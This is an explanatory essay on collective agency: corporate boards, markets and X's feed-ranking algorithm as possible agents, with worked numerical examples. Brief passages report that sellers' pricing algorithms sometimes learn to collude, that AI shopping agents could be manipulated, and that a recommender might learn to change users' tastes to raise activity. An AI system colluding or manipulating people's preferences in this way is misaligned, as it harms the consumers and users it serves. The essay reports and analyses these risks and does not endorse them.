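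The board's view still depends on its members, since it can't change unless a director changes a vote or somebody changes the procedure. The claim is only that it depends on the whole pattern of their opinions and the rule for combining them.

Many groups do not qualify as agents. List gives the example of the pedestrians on a street at a given moment, because treating them as one agent does not explain their behaviour any better. He also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. They may share an intention and achieve something together, but he thinks the agents are still the individuals. An organisation, however, can contain bitter and lasting disagreements and still be an agent, provided that observers need to treat it as one to explain what it does overall. The company remains an agent even if B and C spend years trying to reverse the recall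 policy.

### French's internal decision structure

The philosopher Peter French made an earlier case for corporate agency in a 1979 article and then in his book *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). He distinguished a crowd, which is only the people in it, from an organisation whose identity survives when its members change. He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure. It consists of a chart of positions and levels that fixes who decides what, and rules, usually found in company policy, for recognising when a decision is the corporation's own.

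French borrowed an idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, that one event can have several descriptions and somebody is its agent if they intended it under at least one of them. When directors raise their hands, each casts a vote, perhaps for private reasons. The decision structure lets us also describe the same event as the company deciding to recall a heater because its policy requires it. If one director voted for the recall to embarrass a rival, that doesn't become the company's reason.

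This explains how a company can have a reason that isn't in any particular director's head, but it is a fairly easy test of agency to pass. Suppose the heater company's rules say that a majority vote settles every question. Under French's structure, the company then counts as having decided that the fault is dangerous, that customers would respond, and that there will be no recall. It has followed its chart and rules but contradicted itself. List and Pettit also require the judgements to fit together well enough to guide action.

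Critics also objected that the official structure often doesn't describe how companies really decide. If the chief executive settles a matter by phoning two directors the night before, the board meeting is a formality, and an outsider relying on the organisation chart will look for the decision in the wrong place. French could answer that the real structure is whatever the people in the company treat as binding. But then an observer has to work it out from their conduct rather than from the chart.

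### Commitments as evidence

In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014), Pettit argues that the group agents people recognise can all make commitments to others, such as contracts and promises, as a natural person can. Members who want to build a group rational enough to do this have to give it an identity and integrity of its own. He concludes that such a group is an agent in its own right, not a front for the individuals behind it.

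An outsider can gather evidence about a company by questioning it and holding it to its answers, which nobody can do with a mouse in a grid or a falling stone. Suppose the safety inspector asks the heater company whether the fault is dangerous, whether customers would respond, and whether the company will follow its own policy. A board that votes separately on everything may answer yes, yes and no. The inspector then can't use any of these answers to predict what the company will do next. If the board has committed itself to the premises and acts on them, the inspector can use its answers to predict what it will do about another model with the same fault. If the company does something else, the inspector can complain in terms the company has already accepted.

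The evidence has to include what the company does afterwards, because public relations staff can write consistent letters for an organisation whose departments ignore one another. The inspector would learn more if the company kept a commitment after it became expensive, or openly withdrew it and gave a reason. This standard is harder to apply to a group that makes no promises. A criminal gang, for example, might pursue its goals skilfully without ever committing itself to anyone outside. The ability to make commitments therefore looks like strong evidence of agency, but it is probably not a requirement for agency in the predictive sense.

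Pettit, in *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, counts commercial corporations as agents, along with universities, political parties and states, and says that agency separates them all from informal groups. He also notes that corporations are unusual because their shareholders can sell their shares, if they find buyers, but can't withdraw their capital from the company. A shareholder who opposes a recall can leave, but the board that ordered the recall keeps control of the money. In an informal group, members who disagree can withdraw their contributions, so a commitment made in the group's name may not survive the first serious disagreement.

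Townsend (2013) notes in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that, on Pettit's account, a set of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason at the collective level. But it is hard to see how a collective can do that unless it is already an agent. This puzzle seems less pressing for the heater company than it might for a group of friends, because the founders could each sign the articles that set up a board for separate reasons, and later directors joined a procedure that was already running. That explains how the procedure began, but not when the people following it became one agent. If agency is a matter of degree, there may have been no such point.

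### Ludwig's directors

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig thinks none of this requires a corporate mind. In *Do Corporations Have Minds of Their Own?* (2017), he accepts that people talk as though a corporation had beliefs and interests that differ from those of the people who hold its posts over time. He gives what he calls a deflationary account of such talk, which explains it without assuming any agent beyond the individuals involved.

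His account rests on what philosophers call status functions. A banknote works only because people accept that it counts as money. A post such as company director also depends on acceptance, but a director, unlike a banknote, performs the function partly by acting intentionally in the role. So "the board decided on a recall" describes three people who voted as directors, and others who accept that such a vote settles what the company's staff are supposed to do.

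The discursive dilemma refutes only the cruder view that a group's opinion is the majority's opinion, and Ludwig's account doesn't depend on that view. B can say without contradiction, "I think the recall is a mistake, and as a director I accept that we have adopted it." The explanation accounts for everything that happened in the room in terms of individuals, their opinions, their roles and a rule.

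Defenders of group agency can reply that an explanation in terms of roles gets long. Suppose the company replaces all three directors over five years and keeps recalling heaters with the same fault. We could trace each recall through a different set of people, with different private opinions, who accepted the earlier decisions as binding. We could also say that the company believes the fault is dangerous and has a policy about dangerous faults. This shorter explanation predicts the next recall just as well, and an outsider can use it without knowing who the directors are.

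That reply works for the predictive sense of "agent", and Ludwig's account doesn't obviously conflict with it. The two sides differ over motives. List and Pettit can say that the company has a motive of its own, while on Ludwig's view only the people in their roles have motives. The example of the three-director board can't settle this, because both sides expect the same votes and the same recall. But it can show that anyone who wants to know why the company recalled the heater has to ask about the procedure as well as the directors' opinions.

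### Replacing many agents with one

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extend the predictive approach to agency from single agents to groups, leaving aside the question of minds.

They rely on causal abstraction, a way of checking whether a simple model can stand in for a detailed one. A detailed model of the heater board has three directors with separate opinions, while a simple model has one decision maker called "the board". To compare them, a researcher needs a translation from states of the detailed model into states of the simple one. The researcher changes something in the detailed model, for example by convincing C that the fault is dangerous, works out how the directors will vote, and translates the outcome. The researcher then starts again, but translates the change first and works out what the single decision maker would do. If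 the two results agree for every change the translation covers, the simple model is a valid abstraction. If the single decision maker also responds rationally to some goal, the group is a collective agent.

One of the paper's examples is actor-critic, a common design for machine learning systems. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Neither has the job of maximising the reward, but if the critic predicts well, the actor ends up choosing whatever brings the most reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with one reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction of the pair. A company could work similarly if its sales managers cared only about their ratings and the people who rated them cared only about forecasting profit accurately. The company would behave as though it sought profit, although nobody in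 either department had that aim.

Sharing an aim isn't enough to make a group one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who get the same payoff and each choose between option 0 and option 1. They get 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would take the 2. But when two separate agents have both chosen 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep choosing 0 indefinitely. For the same reason, two departments can keep using an old software system even though both would benefit from a new one. If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, the pair does behave like one agent. Whether a group is a collective agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about each other, even when their goals don't change.

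### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

The paper's largest example is a computer simulation of pollution. It has five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, between 99 and 412 in each. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffer from the world total. Each country uses a voting procedure to choose its level. To treat the countries as agents, Jørgensen and colleagues gave each one a utility function of the same form as a citizen's:

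$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q_W^2$$

Here $q_c$ is the country's own pollution and $Q_W$ is the world total, while $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$ say how much the country cares about the benefits and the costs. If every country does the best it can given what the others do, country $c$ will choose

$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c} Q_W$$

which means that it pollutes less when the world total is higher. This gives the model some content, because it predicts how a country will react to the others as well as what it will do by itself.

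The researchers then reduced the citizens' appetite for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into new preferences for the five countries. They tested the resulting predictions on 500 changes the network had not seen, and compared them with a baseline forecast that pollution would stay at its level before the preferences changed.

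| Voting procedure | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments between them give them an incentive to report honestly. The country then picks the level of pollution that gives its citizens the greatest total benefit. The researchers admit that this is unrealistic. The result is also the least surprising, because the citizens' utility functions add up to a function of exactly the form the researchers had assumed for the country. They knew in advance that treating each country as an agent would be exactly right, so the remaining 5% of the error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

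Median voting, where each country adopts the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels, is more informative because nothing guarantees that five countries voting this way will behave like five agents with utility functions of the assumed form. The prediction error still fell by 88.6%, which is good evidence that a fairly ordinary voting rule can make a collection of people behave approximately like one agent.

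Under the random dictator procedure, each country picks one citizen at random and acts on that person's preferences. Once the dictator is known, the country behaves exactly like an agent, namely the dictator. But it has no stable preferences that an observer could work out from those of its citizens, because the next draw will probably pick someone else. A company whose policy changes with whoever is in charge would be unpredictable for the same reason. A company with a permanent dictator would be easy to predict, but any goals ascribed to it would be that person's.

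The comparison is weak because the baseline assumes that citizens' preferences have no effect on pollution, which makes it easy to beat whenever they do. A neural network that predicted pollution directly from the preferences, without treating countries as agents, might have done as well under the first two procedures. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. Unlike in a real electorate, a researcher can look up the simulated voters' utility functions.

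### When a group cannot be an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, roughly, that if each part of a group follows a policy that stays fixed however the rest of the system works, the group as a whole can't be a non-trivial agent. They call an agent non-trivial if its way of responding to information changes in at least some circumstances.

In a complaints office where each clerk follows a printed form, the clerks' responses vary with what customers write. But if replacements for heaters that caught fire turned out to catch fire too, the clerks would keep sending them because the form requires it. The office doesn't adapt its way of handling letters to the results. No description of the office as a single decision maker that meets two further conditions can make it a non-trivial agent.

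One condition is that every arrangement possible in the simple model must correspond to a change somebody could make in the detailed one, so that a researcher can't invent circumstances that could never arise. The other is that the simple model must keep the distinctions the group acts on. Suppose the clerks replace heaters that smoke and refund heaters that rattle, and a manager's summary calls both "faulty". If rattling becomes more common, the office will appear to have shifted its policy on faulty heaters from replacement to refunds, but only because the summary combines the two faults. The clerks are still treating each fault as they did before.

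The theorem works in only one direction, so it doesn't follow that a group of flexible people is an agent, as the two departments with the old software show. It also doesn't cover most whole companies, because their employees change how they work when circumstances change. Jørgensen and colleagues call it a first example and hope for a fuller theory of when collective agency emerges. The theorem seems most useful for parts of an organisation that run on fixed procedures, where it gives an investigator a specific thing to check: whether anybody can alter the procedure when it stops working.

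### Departments and whole companies

The way a real company makes decisions is a better guide to whether it is an agent than its size or the sincerity of its mission statement. If the heater company changed what its three directors vote on, it could become easier or harder to predict as a single decision maker, even if the directors and their opinions stayed the same.

Whether a company acts as a single agent can be a matter of degree. An investigator can compare how well they predict its reactions when they treat it as one decision maker with stable goals and when they treat it as several departments with their own goals. The result may differ between kinds of decision. A company might respond as a unit to a threat to its profits, because the finance department controls every budget, while each factory manager responds to safety warnings as they prefer.

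Agency can exist in one part of a company and not in the whole. Suppose the heater company sets up a safety committee that votes on premises, records them and applies them to each new model, while the company's regional sales managers each decide what to do with the stock in their own warehouses. The committee may well qualify as a group agent, and an inspector who knows its past judgements can predict its next one. But one manager will destroy the faulty heaters, another will sell them at a discount, and a third will wait to see what the others do, so the company as a whole has no settled policy on faulty heaters, even though its committee has one.

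The complaints office with its printed forms isn't an agent, but it may belong to a company that is, if managers monitor the results and rewrite the forms when they stop serving the company's aims. Someone who deals only with the clerks would see a mechanism, but would be wrong to infer that nobody will react when a new law makes the forms expensive to follow.

So an inspector who gets a promise from the safety committee needs to find out whether warehouse staff will act on it. The heaters may still be on sale in the next region even if the committee's chair sincerely believes that the company has made a commitment, and a court might agree with the chair under its rules about whose decisions count as the company's.

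## Why a market responds to pressure but has no consistent preferences

A market has no board and nobody who can call a meeting, yet it coordinates far more people than any company employs. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained how in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and short-lived. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Officials who tried to collect this knowledge as statistics would have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and would lose the details that matter for a particular decision.

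Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way the price goes up, and people who use tin economise without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer and more expensive, so the users of those economise too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek wrote that "the whole acts as one market" because the participants' limited fields of vision overlap. He thought a single mind with all the information might just conceivably have reached the same solution.

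The people involved share no aim. The mining company wants a high price for tin, and the cannery wants a low one. The price system also has no designer whose objective it might serve, since in Hayek's view people stumbled on it without understanding it. An observer therefore has to infer any goals a market has from its behavior.

### Price caps and what follows them

A price cap stops a market from rationing goods in its usual way, so an observer can see whether another way emerges, as it might if the market were an agent. Hayek noted that even when quoted prices become rigid, the forces that would have acted through price still act to a considerable extent through the other terms of a contract.

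In March 2026, Thailand was holding diesel at 33 baht a litre while the war with Iran pushed up world oil prices. Malay Mail's *Long lines at petrol stations in Thailand as shortages worsen* (2026) reports that drivers queued from Bangkok to Chiang Rai, some stations limited purchases, and one ran dry after receiving a third of its usual diesel. A delivery rider who normally made 30 to 50 baht an hour lost that income whenever she went looking for fuel. The cap was not the only cause of the shortages. The war had also disrupted shipping, and officials blamed distribution bottlenecks. Romania limited the margins of refiners and fuel retailers that spring. According to Știrile ProTV's *Orașele care au rămas fără benzină și motorină la pompe*, prices fell, demand jumped and some stations ran out. In one village, drivers who wanted ordinary diesel had to buy the more expensive premium kind.

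There is much more evidence about rents. *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research*, a review by the economist Konstantin Kholodilin, covers 60 studies from 18 countries. Of the 18 studies of controlled rents, 14 found that the controls lowered them. But every study of housing quality found that controlled homes deteriorated, and rents for uncontrolled homes generally rose. Some landlords also asked for "key money", an unofficial payment for getting the tenancy. *A visual essay in housing economics* reports that, on average across 112 studies, rents fell by 9.4% in controlled homes and rose by 4.8% in uncontrolled ones nearby.

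Markets also recover from many disruptions. Hayek attributed the steady flow of goods to constant small adjustments, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver. A market can look a lot like an agent because it persists, adapts and gets round obstacles. But markets don't always recover completely. Kholodilin warns in a review that ending rent control won't necessarily revive private renting quickly, because decades of control can turn a city of tenants into one of homeowners.

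Even if individuals' motives explain all of these reactions, that doesn't settle whether the market is an agent. A landlord who can't raise the rent skimps on repairs to save money, and a tenant offers key money to get the flat. Neither is trying to keep the market going. But a company may be an agent even if its directors vote for private reasons. The test is whether a single goal predicts the whole pattern.

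It is hard to find a goal that predicts how a market will respond to a price cap. If the market's goal were to get goods to whoever will pay the most, key money (a side payment to a landlord for a lease) would serve it. But a queue favours people with time to spare, and a limit on each purchase spreads fuel around regardless of what anyone would pay. An observer who ascribed that goal to the market would not know which of these to expect. Somebody who knew how closely the police watched for side payments, and how easily landlords could skip repairs, would make better predictions. When people want more of something than there is, some kind of rationing has to follow, whatever anybody's goals are.

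A more carefully chosen goal might fit the market's behavior better. Economists have a precise test for this: they ask whether the market's total purchases could be the choices of one consumer with consistent preferences. They call this imagined consumer a **representative agent**.

### Two consistent shoppers

Suppose a market has two customers, a tea drinker and a coffee drinker, each with 60 to spend. The table shows their purchases at two sets of prices.

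| Prices | Tea drinker | Coffee drinker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea 2, coffee 1 | 29 tea, 2 coffee | 15 tea, 30 coffee | 44 tea, 32 coffee |
| Tea 1, coffee 2 | 30 tea, 15 coffee | 2 tea, 29 coffee | 32 tea, 44 coffee |

If a consistent shopper picks one basket when they could afford another, they should not pick the second when they could afford the first. Economists call this rule the weak axiom of revealed preference, and both customers obey it. When tea is cheap, the tea drinker could buy 29 teas and 2 coffees for 33, but chooses 30 teas and 15 coffees. When tea is expensive, the chosen basket would cost 75, more than the tea drinker has. The same is true of the coffee drinker with the prices reversed.

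The customers' combined purchases break the rule. Together they have 120 to spend. At the first prices they buy 44 teas and 32 coffees, although 32 teas and 44 coffees would have cost only 108. At the second prices they buy 32 teas and 44 coffees, although the first basket would now have cost only 108. If the market were one shopper, it would have to prefer each basket to the other, which is inconsistent with any stable set of desires.

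Each customer follows a simple rule, buying about 30 cups of a favourite drink and spending whatever is left on the other one. When tea gets cheaper and coffee more expensive, the tea drinker has money to spare for coffee, while the coffee drinker has to give up nearly all the tea. Total purchases of tea therefore fall from 44 cups to 32, even though its price halves. Economists call the cause an income effect, because the change in prices makes some people richer and others poorer, and they spend differently as a result.

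The heater company's board had a similar problem: its three directors were each consistent, but their majority votes contradicted each other. But the board had to give reasons to a safety inspector, and it could change what it voted on. Nobody in the tea and coffee market has any reason to fix the contradiction, because both customers got the best basket they could afford.

### The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem

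The example has only two customers and two sets of prices. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out how irregular a whole market could be when people earn their income by selling things they own. Their results concern excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already have.

*Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (Toda and Walsh, 2024) reviews what followed. Three features of an ordinary consumer's excess demand still hold when we add all consumers' demands together. It changes with prices without sudden jumps. Its total value is zero, because people spend exactly what their possessions are worth. Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing. The theorem is that no other feature has to hold. Any pattern of excess demand with those three features could be produced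 by some group of perfectly consistent consumers. Debreu's version needs only as many consumers as there are goods, and covers all prices except those very close to zero.

So knowing that everyone in a market is rational tells us almost nothing about how the market as a whole will respond to prices. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) describes an earlier proof by Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch that this holds even if everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income. The theorem shows that markets can behave strangely, but not how often real markets do.

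It also affects the claim that markets recover. Toda and Walsh describe two people who own equal amounts of two goods, where one person cares mostly about the first good and the other about the second. Supply equals demand at a single price under one common textbook utility function, but can do so at three prices under another. In the second case, if each person puts nine times as much weight on their favourite good, the second good can cost about 0.31, 1 or 3.25 times as much as the first.

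The middle price is unstable. If the first good becomes slightly more expensive, people want more of it, which pushes its price up further. After a small shock, the market could therefore settle at either of the other two prices, one favouring the first person and the other the second. Neither person's tastes or possessions would have changed, though an observer might say that the market had changed its mind.

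### A representative that disagrees with everyone

Many economic models treat all consumers as one representative agent. Kirman called this practice unjustified and usually misleading, and thought economists should abandon it. In his most striking argument, he grants that such an agent exists and that its choices always match the market's total purchases.

He reports a numerical example by the economist Michael Jerison in which two people receive fixed shares of total income. Both prefer situation B to situation A, but the representative prefers A. This can happen because the representative reproduces only the totals, which leave out who gets what. It can't happen if everyone in B could still afford what they bought in A, because the representative could then afford the total from A as well, and its choice of B would show that it preferred B. But many economic policies leave at least one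 person unable to afford what they bought before, so a government that judged policies by the representative's welfare could adopt one that everybody dislikes.

Kirman also pointed out that a representative may no longer represent the market after a policy changes. He cites a study of stricter margin requirements, which limit how much traders can borrow to buy shares. The new rule affected only some traders. Economists could construct one representative for the market before the rule and another for the market after it, but these were different agents, and the first gave misleading predictions about the rule's effects.

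### When a market does behave like one person

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman found the conditions under which one demand function can stand in for a whole population, however income is distributed. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) explains that everyone, rich or poor, has to spend an extra pound in the same way. Moving money from one person to another then leaves total demand for each good unchanged. This means that people's Engel curves, which show how their purchases vary with income, have to be straight and parallel.

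Two kinds of preferences essentially meet this standard. In the first, everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every income (identical homothetic preferences). In the second, everyone spends any extra income on the same good (quasi-linear preferences). The tea drinker and the coffee drinker fit neither description. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2023) says that Gorman's representative "almost never exists."

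A market behaves like one consistent consumer even when people's tastes differ, as long as each person's spending proportions don't depend on their income and incomes don't depend on prices. Suppose one person always spends 80% of their income on tea and another always spends 20%. If they have equal incomes, together they spend 50% on tea. If the tea lover has three-quarters of the income, they spend 65%. By a fair test, this market is an agent in the predictive sense, but its preferences change whenever somebody redistributes income.

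Large differences between people can also make a market more orderly. Kirman describes an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which tastes are so spread out that total demand is well behaved and prices settle at a single stable equilibrium. Grandmont assumed only that people stayed within their budgets, not that they chose rationally. *Equilibrium Stability and Uniqueness with a Large Number of Commodities* (2026) also relies on diverse preferences to limit income effects when there are many goods. Real markets may well be much better behaved than the worst cases the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem allows. But if variety alone can produce order, an orderly market is poor evidence of a single rational mind.

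### What a competitive market maximises

There is a respectable argument that markets do have a goal. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i U_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \frac{1}{\text{marginal utility of income of person } i}$$

DeLong (2003) derives the weights in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*. If moving a crumb of bread from one person to another raised the weighted sum of people's well-being, the market's allocation would not be the maximum, so one person's weighted loss must equal the other's weighted gain. In equilibrium, the value each person gets from a bit more bread is its price multiplied by the value they get from an extra £1. The price is the same for both people, so it cancels out, and a person's weight must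 be high when an extra £1 is worth little to them.

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that someone with ten times the income gets a tenth of the value from an extra pound. Under this assumption, if one person has an income of £90 and another has £10, the market's allocation maximises a weighted sum of their utilities in which the first person counts nine times as much. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short note on Negishi's paper, concludes that the desires of people with the least need get the greatest weight.

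This result about efficiency is valid, but it doesn't show that the market has a motive. DeLong notes that every efficient allocation maximises some weighted sum, so one can always find weights that fit, much as one can always find a desire that fits Dennett's lectern. Negishi had to look for the weights at which each person's purchases would cost exactly what that person could spend. If a tax moves 40 from the richer person to the poorer one, they have 50 each and the weights become equal. The market's apparent preferences have changed because the government changed who owned what. The result also assumes that nobody has market power and that no trade harms a bystander.

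Modellers who use Negishi weights in climate economics models take a position on global inequality, whether or not they say so. Stanton (2009), in *Negishi Welfare Weights*, objects that the weights freeze the current distribution of income between world regions. Without them, models that maximise global welfare would recommend equalising incomes across regions.

### Aligning something without desires

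A market responds to pressure through a feedback process. Shortages and surpluses change prices, people respond for their own reasons, and their responses change the shortages and surpluses. Prices can resemble beliefs in some ways, since they reflect news that most traders haven't heard and can turn out to be wrong.

Even the beliefs implied by market prices depend on who has the money. Suppose two traders can buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if drought ruins the harvest. One has 90 and thinks the chance is 30%, while the other has 10 and thinks it is 80%. If both have logarithmic utility, the ticket will trade at 0.35, the average of their opinions weighted by wealth. If they swapped wealth, it would trade at 0.75, even though neither had learned anything new about the weather. Prices can also move sharply without much news, as American share prices did in the flash crash of 2010.

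*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers how AI systems that shop on people's behalf might affect prices. The systems will sometimes misjudge what their users want. In a large market, these errors will cancel out if they are independent and average zero. But if many systems favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them, prices may stop reflecting what people want. Sellers' pricing algorithms can also distort prices, since they sometimes learn to collude.

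A market has no stable desires to align with human interests, but people can change who owns what, which trades are legal and which costs the buyer or seller has to pay. If a factory poisons a river, the people downstream may care enormously, but the price of the factory's products doesn't include their losses. A tax on the pollution can add those losses to the price without persuading anyone to care about the river. Redistributing income changes whose wants count. These are choices about whose interests the market should serve, and so is leaving everything alone, because that keeps the current weighting of people's interests.

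A government that restricts one term of a trade should expect the other terms to change. If it caps rents, it can inspect the condition of flats and look for key money from the start, instead of waiting to find out which terms have changed. The people who get round the cap are agents even if the market is not, so a court can still fine a landlord for taking key money.

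## How a feed algorithm comes to behave as if it had aims

Unlike a market, a feed runs on a formula that particular people wrote and can rewrite. Companies usually keep these formulas secret, but on 13 August 2026 X (formerly Twitter) published much of the code behind "For You", its default feed, along with the numbers used to rank posts. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers couldn't learn to get round them. Readers commenting on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* pointed out that outsiders can't check whether the company runs the code it published. Even so, outsiders can now follow a ranking from start to finish in the published code.

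### From thousands of posts to thirty-five

When a user opens X, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. A separate search finds others, from accounts the user doesn't follow, that resemble posts the user has reacted to before. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

A neural network then uses the user's past reactions to estimate how they would react to each remaining post. X (2026) says in its documentation that it has removed every hand-designed measure of relevance. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. They include the chances that the user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it.

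The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main weights in X's ranking algorithm: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a copied link and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will take that action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X's engineers added a note explaining this the day after the release, because people had divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so reports would hardly affect the ranking if their weight were small.

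The software then adjusts the scores. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, which stops one person from filling the feed. A post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75%. The software next spreads out posts that are too similar, selects 50, checks them for rule violations, and shows 35.

### Ranking two posts

Suppose an algorithm is ranking two posts for the top of a user's feed, a friend's photograph of her new allotment and a stranger's insult aimed at the party the user votes for. The table uses X's weights but invented probabilities, and the example omits the other fifty-odd predictions.

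| Action | Weight | Friend's photo: probability | Contribution | Stranger's insult: probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Share copied link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.02% | −0.009 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.005% | −0.012 |
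| Sum | | | 0.104 | | 0.195 |
| After the 0.75 multiplier for strangers | | | 0.104 | | 0.146 |

The formula ranks the insult above the photo, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo and five times as likely to press "not interested" on the insult. The insult ranks higher because the user is more likely to reply to it, and the formula gives a reply the same weight whether it is grateful or furious.

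Changing one weight reverses the result, even though the network's predictions about both posts stay the same. In July 2026, X began adding 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and the user follow each other. If the friend's photo qualifies, its 0.5% chance of a reply adds 0.100 to its score instead of 0.025, and the photo ranks above the other post, 0.179 to 0.146.

### Reactions, retraining and experiments

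*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which people's behaviour becomes data, the data shape the algorithm, and the algorithm determines what people see and therefore how they behave next. Suppose the user replies angrily to the insult. The reply is added to the history the network uses for its next predictions, and when engineers retrain the network, the insult becomes another example of a post that drew a reply. If the predicted chance of a reply to the next similar insult rises from 4% to 6%, its score rises from 0.146 to 0.221.

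A post that nobody sees gets no reactions, so there may never be evidence to correct a mistaken prediction that users would ignore it. X's code partly deals with this by moving one little-seen post by a minor author up to around fifteenth place.

The people who write posts adapt as well. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. As a result, the posts being ranked change even if the ranking formula stays the same.

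Company staff run a slower loop on top of this one. They show a new version of the feed to a random group of users, compare that group with everyone else, and tend to keep the change if it raises the measures they have chosen. X's code includes a tool that sorts each pair of post and viewer into one of a hundred fixed groups, so that staff can experiment by withholding the post from the viewer in some of the groups.

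A team might try twenty changes to a feed each year and keep those that make people open the app more often. One change might give replies slightly more weight and pass the test because people who have quarrelled come back to read the answers. Nobody on the team has to know why it passed. After several years of such tests, the feed might look as if someone had designed it to start quarrels.

X has changed the weights in its feed algorithm. When Twitter published some of its code in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts or 54 likes, according to figures in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*. By August 2026, a reply counted as much as 5 reposts or 10 likes, unless the post came from a mutual follower. Anyone who attributes a goal to the feed therefore has to say which version they mean.

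### Four places a motive could sit

When somebody says that the algorithm wants to make them angry, the motive they describe might belong to the software, because of the objective its engineers gave it, to managers who planned the result, or to the users whose clicks the software follows. There may also be no such motive, and the anger may be a by-product.

X trains the network in its feed software to predict reactions, not to cause them. In training, correctly predicting that a user will scroll past a post counts as much as correctly predicting a reply. A separate piece of code then sorts the posts by a weighted score of the predicted reactions. This arrangement resembles the actor-critic pair, in which one part predicts and another chooses. Together, the network and the sorting code select the posts that will probably get the highest weighted total of reactions, but the network would be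 just as accurate if the code sorted them in reverse order.

An intervention like the July change can also distinguish an agent from a device that follows a fixed rule. If the feed had pursued angry replies as a goal, it would have had a reason to look for another way to get them once friends' posts began to outrank strangers' insults. But posts that bait people into anger fell by an order of magnitude, according to Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. A recommender trained by trial and error to raise each user's activity over many months would be a more serious candidate for having a motive, because it might learn that changing the user's tastes increases activity.

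Managers have goals. Narayanan explains that companies want advertising revenue and users who come back, but neither goal specifies which post the software should show one person at one moment. Companies use engagement as a proxy because they can measure it immediately for every post. YouTube used to rank videos by how likely people were to click on them, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and in 2012 it switched to expected watch time. The ranking software could not have made that change itself. The switch suggests that people at YouTube had a goal beyond clicks, which clicks no longer served.

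404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier saying that the company was "aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". His statement is more direct evidence about managers. But someone can know about an effect without aiming at it, and the decision to change the weight is evidence against the theory that managers wanted the anger for its own sake. They may have wanted the replies and tolerated the anger. Bier didn't say when the company found out. If managers had known for two years and rejected earlier fixes because people would use X less, that would be much stronger evidence of their priorities than the ranking code is.

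### What people reply to

A common defence of feeds is that they only give people what they click on. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what people engage with to what they say they care about. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed a browser extension that recorded their For You feed and their feed of followed accounts. They also answered a questionnaire about 19 values, and the study measured which of those values the posts expressed.

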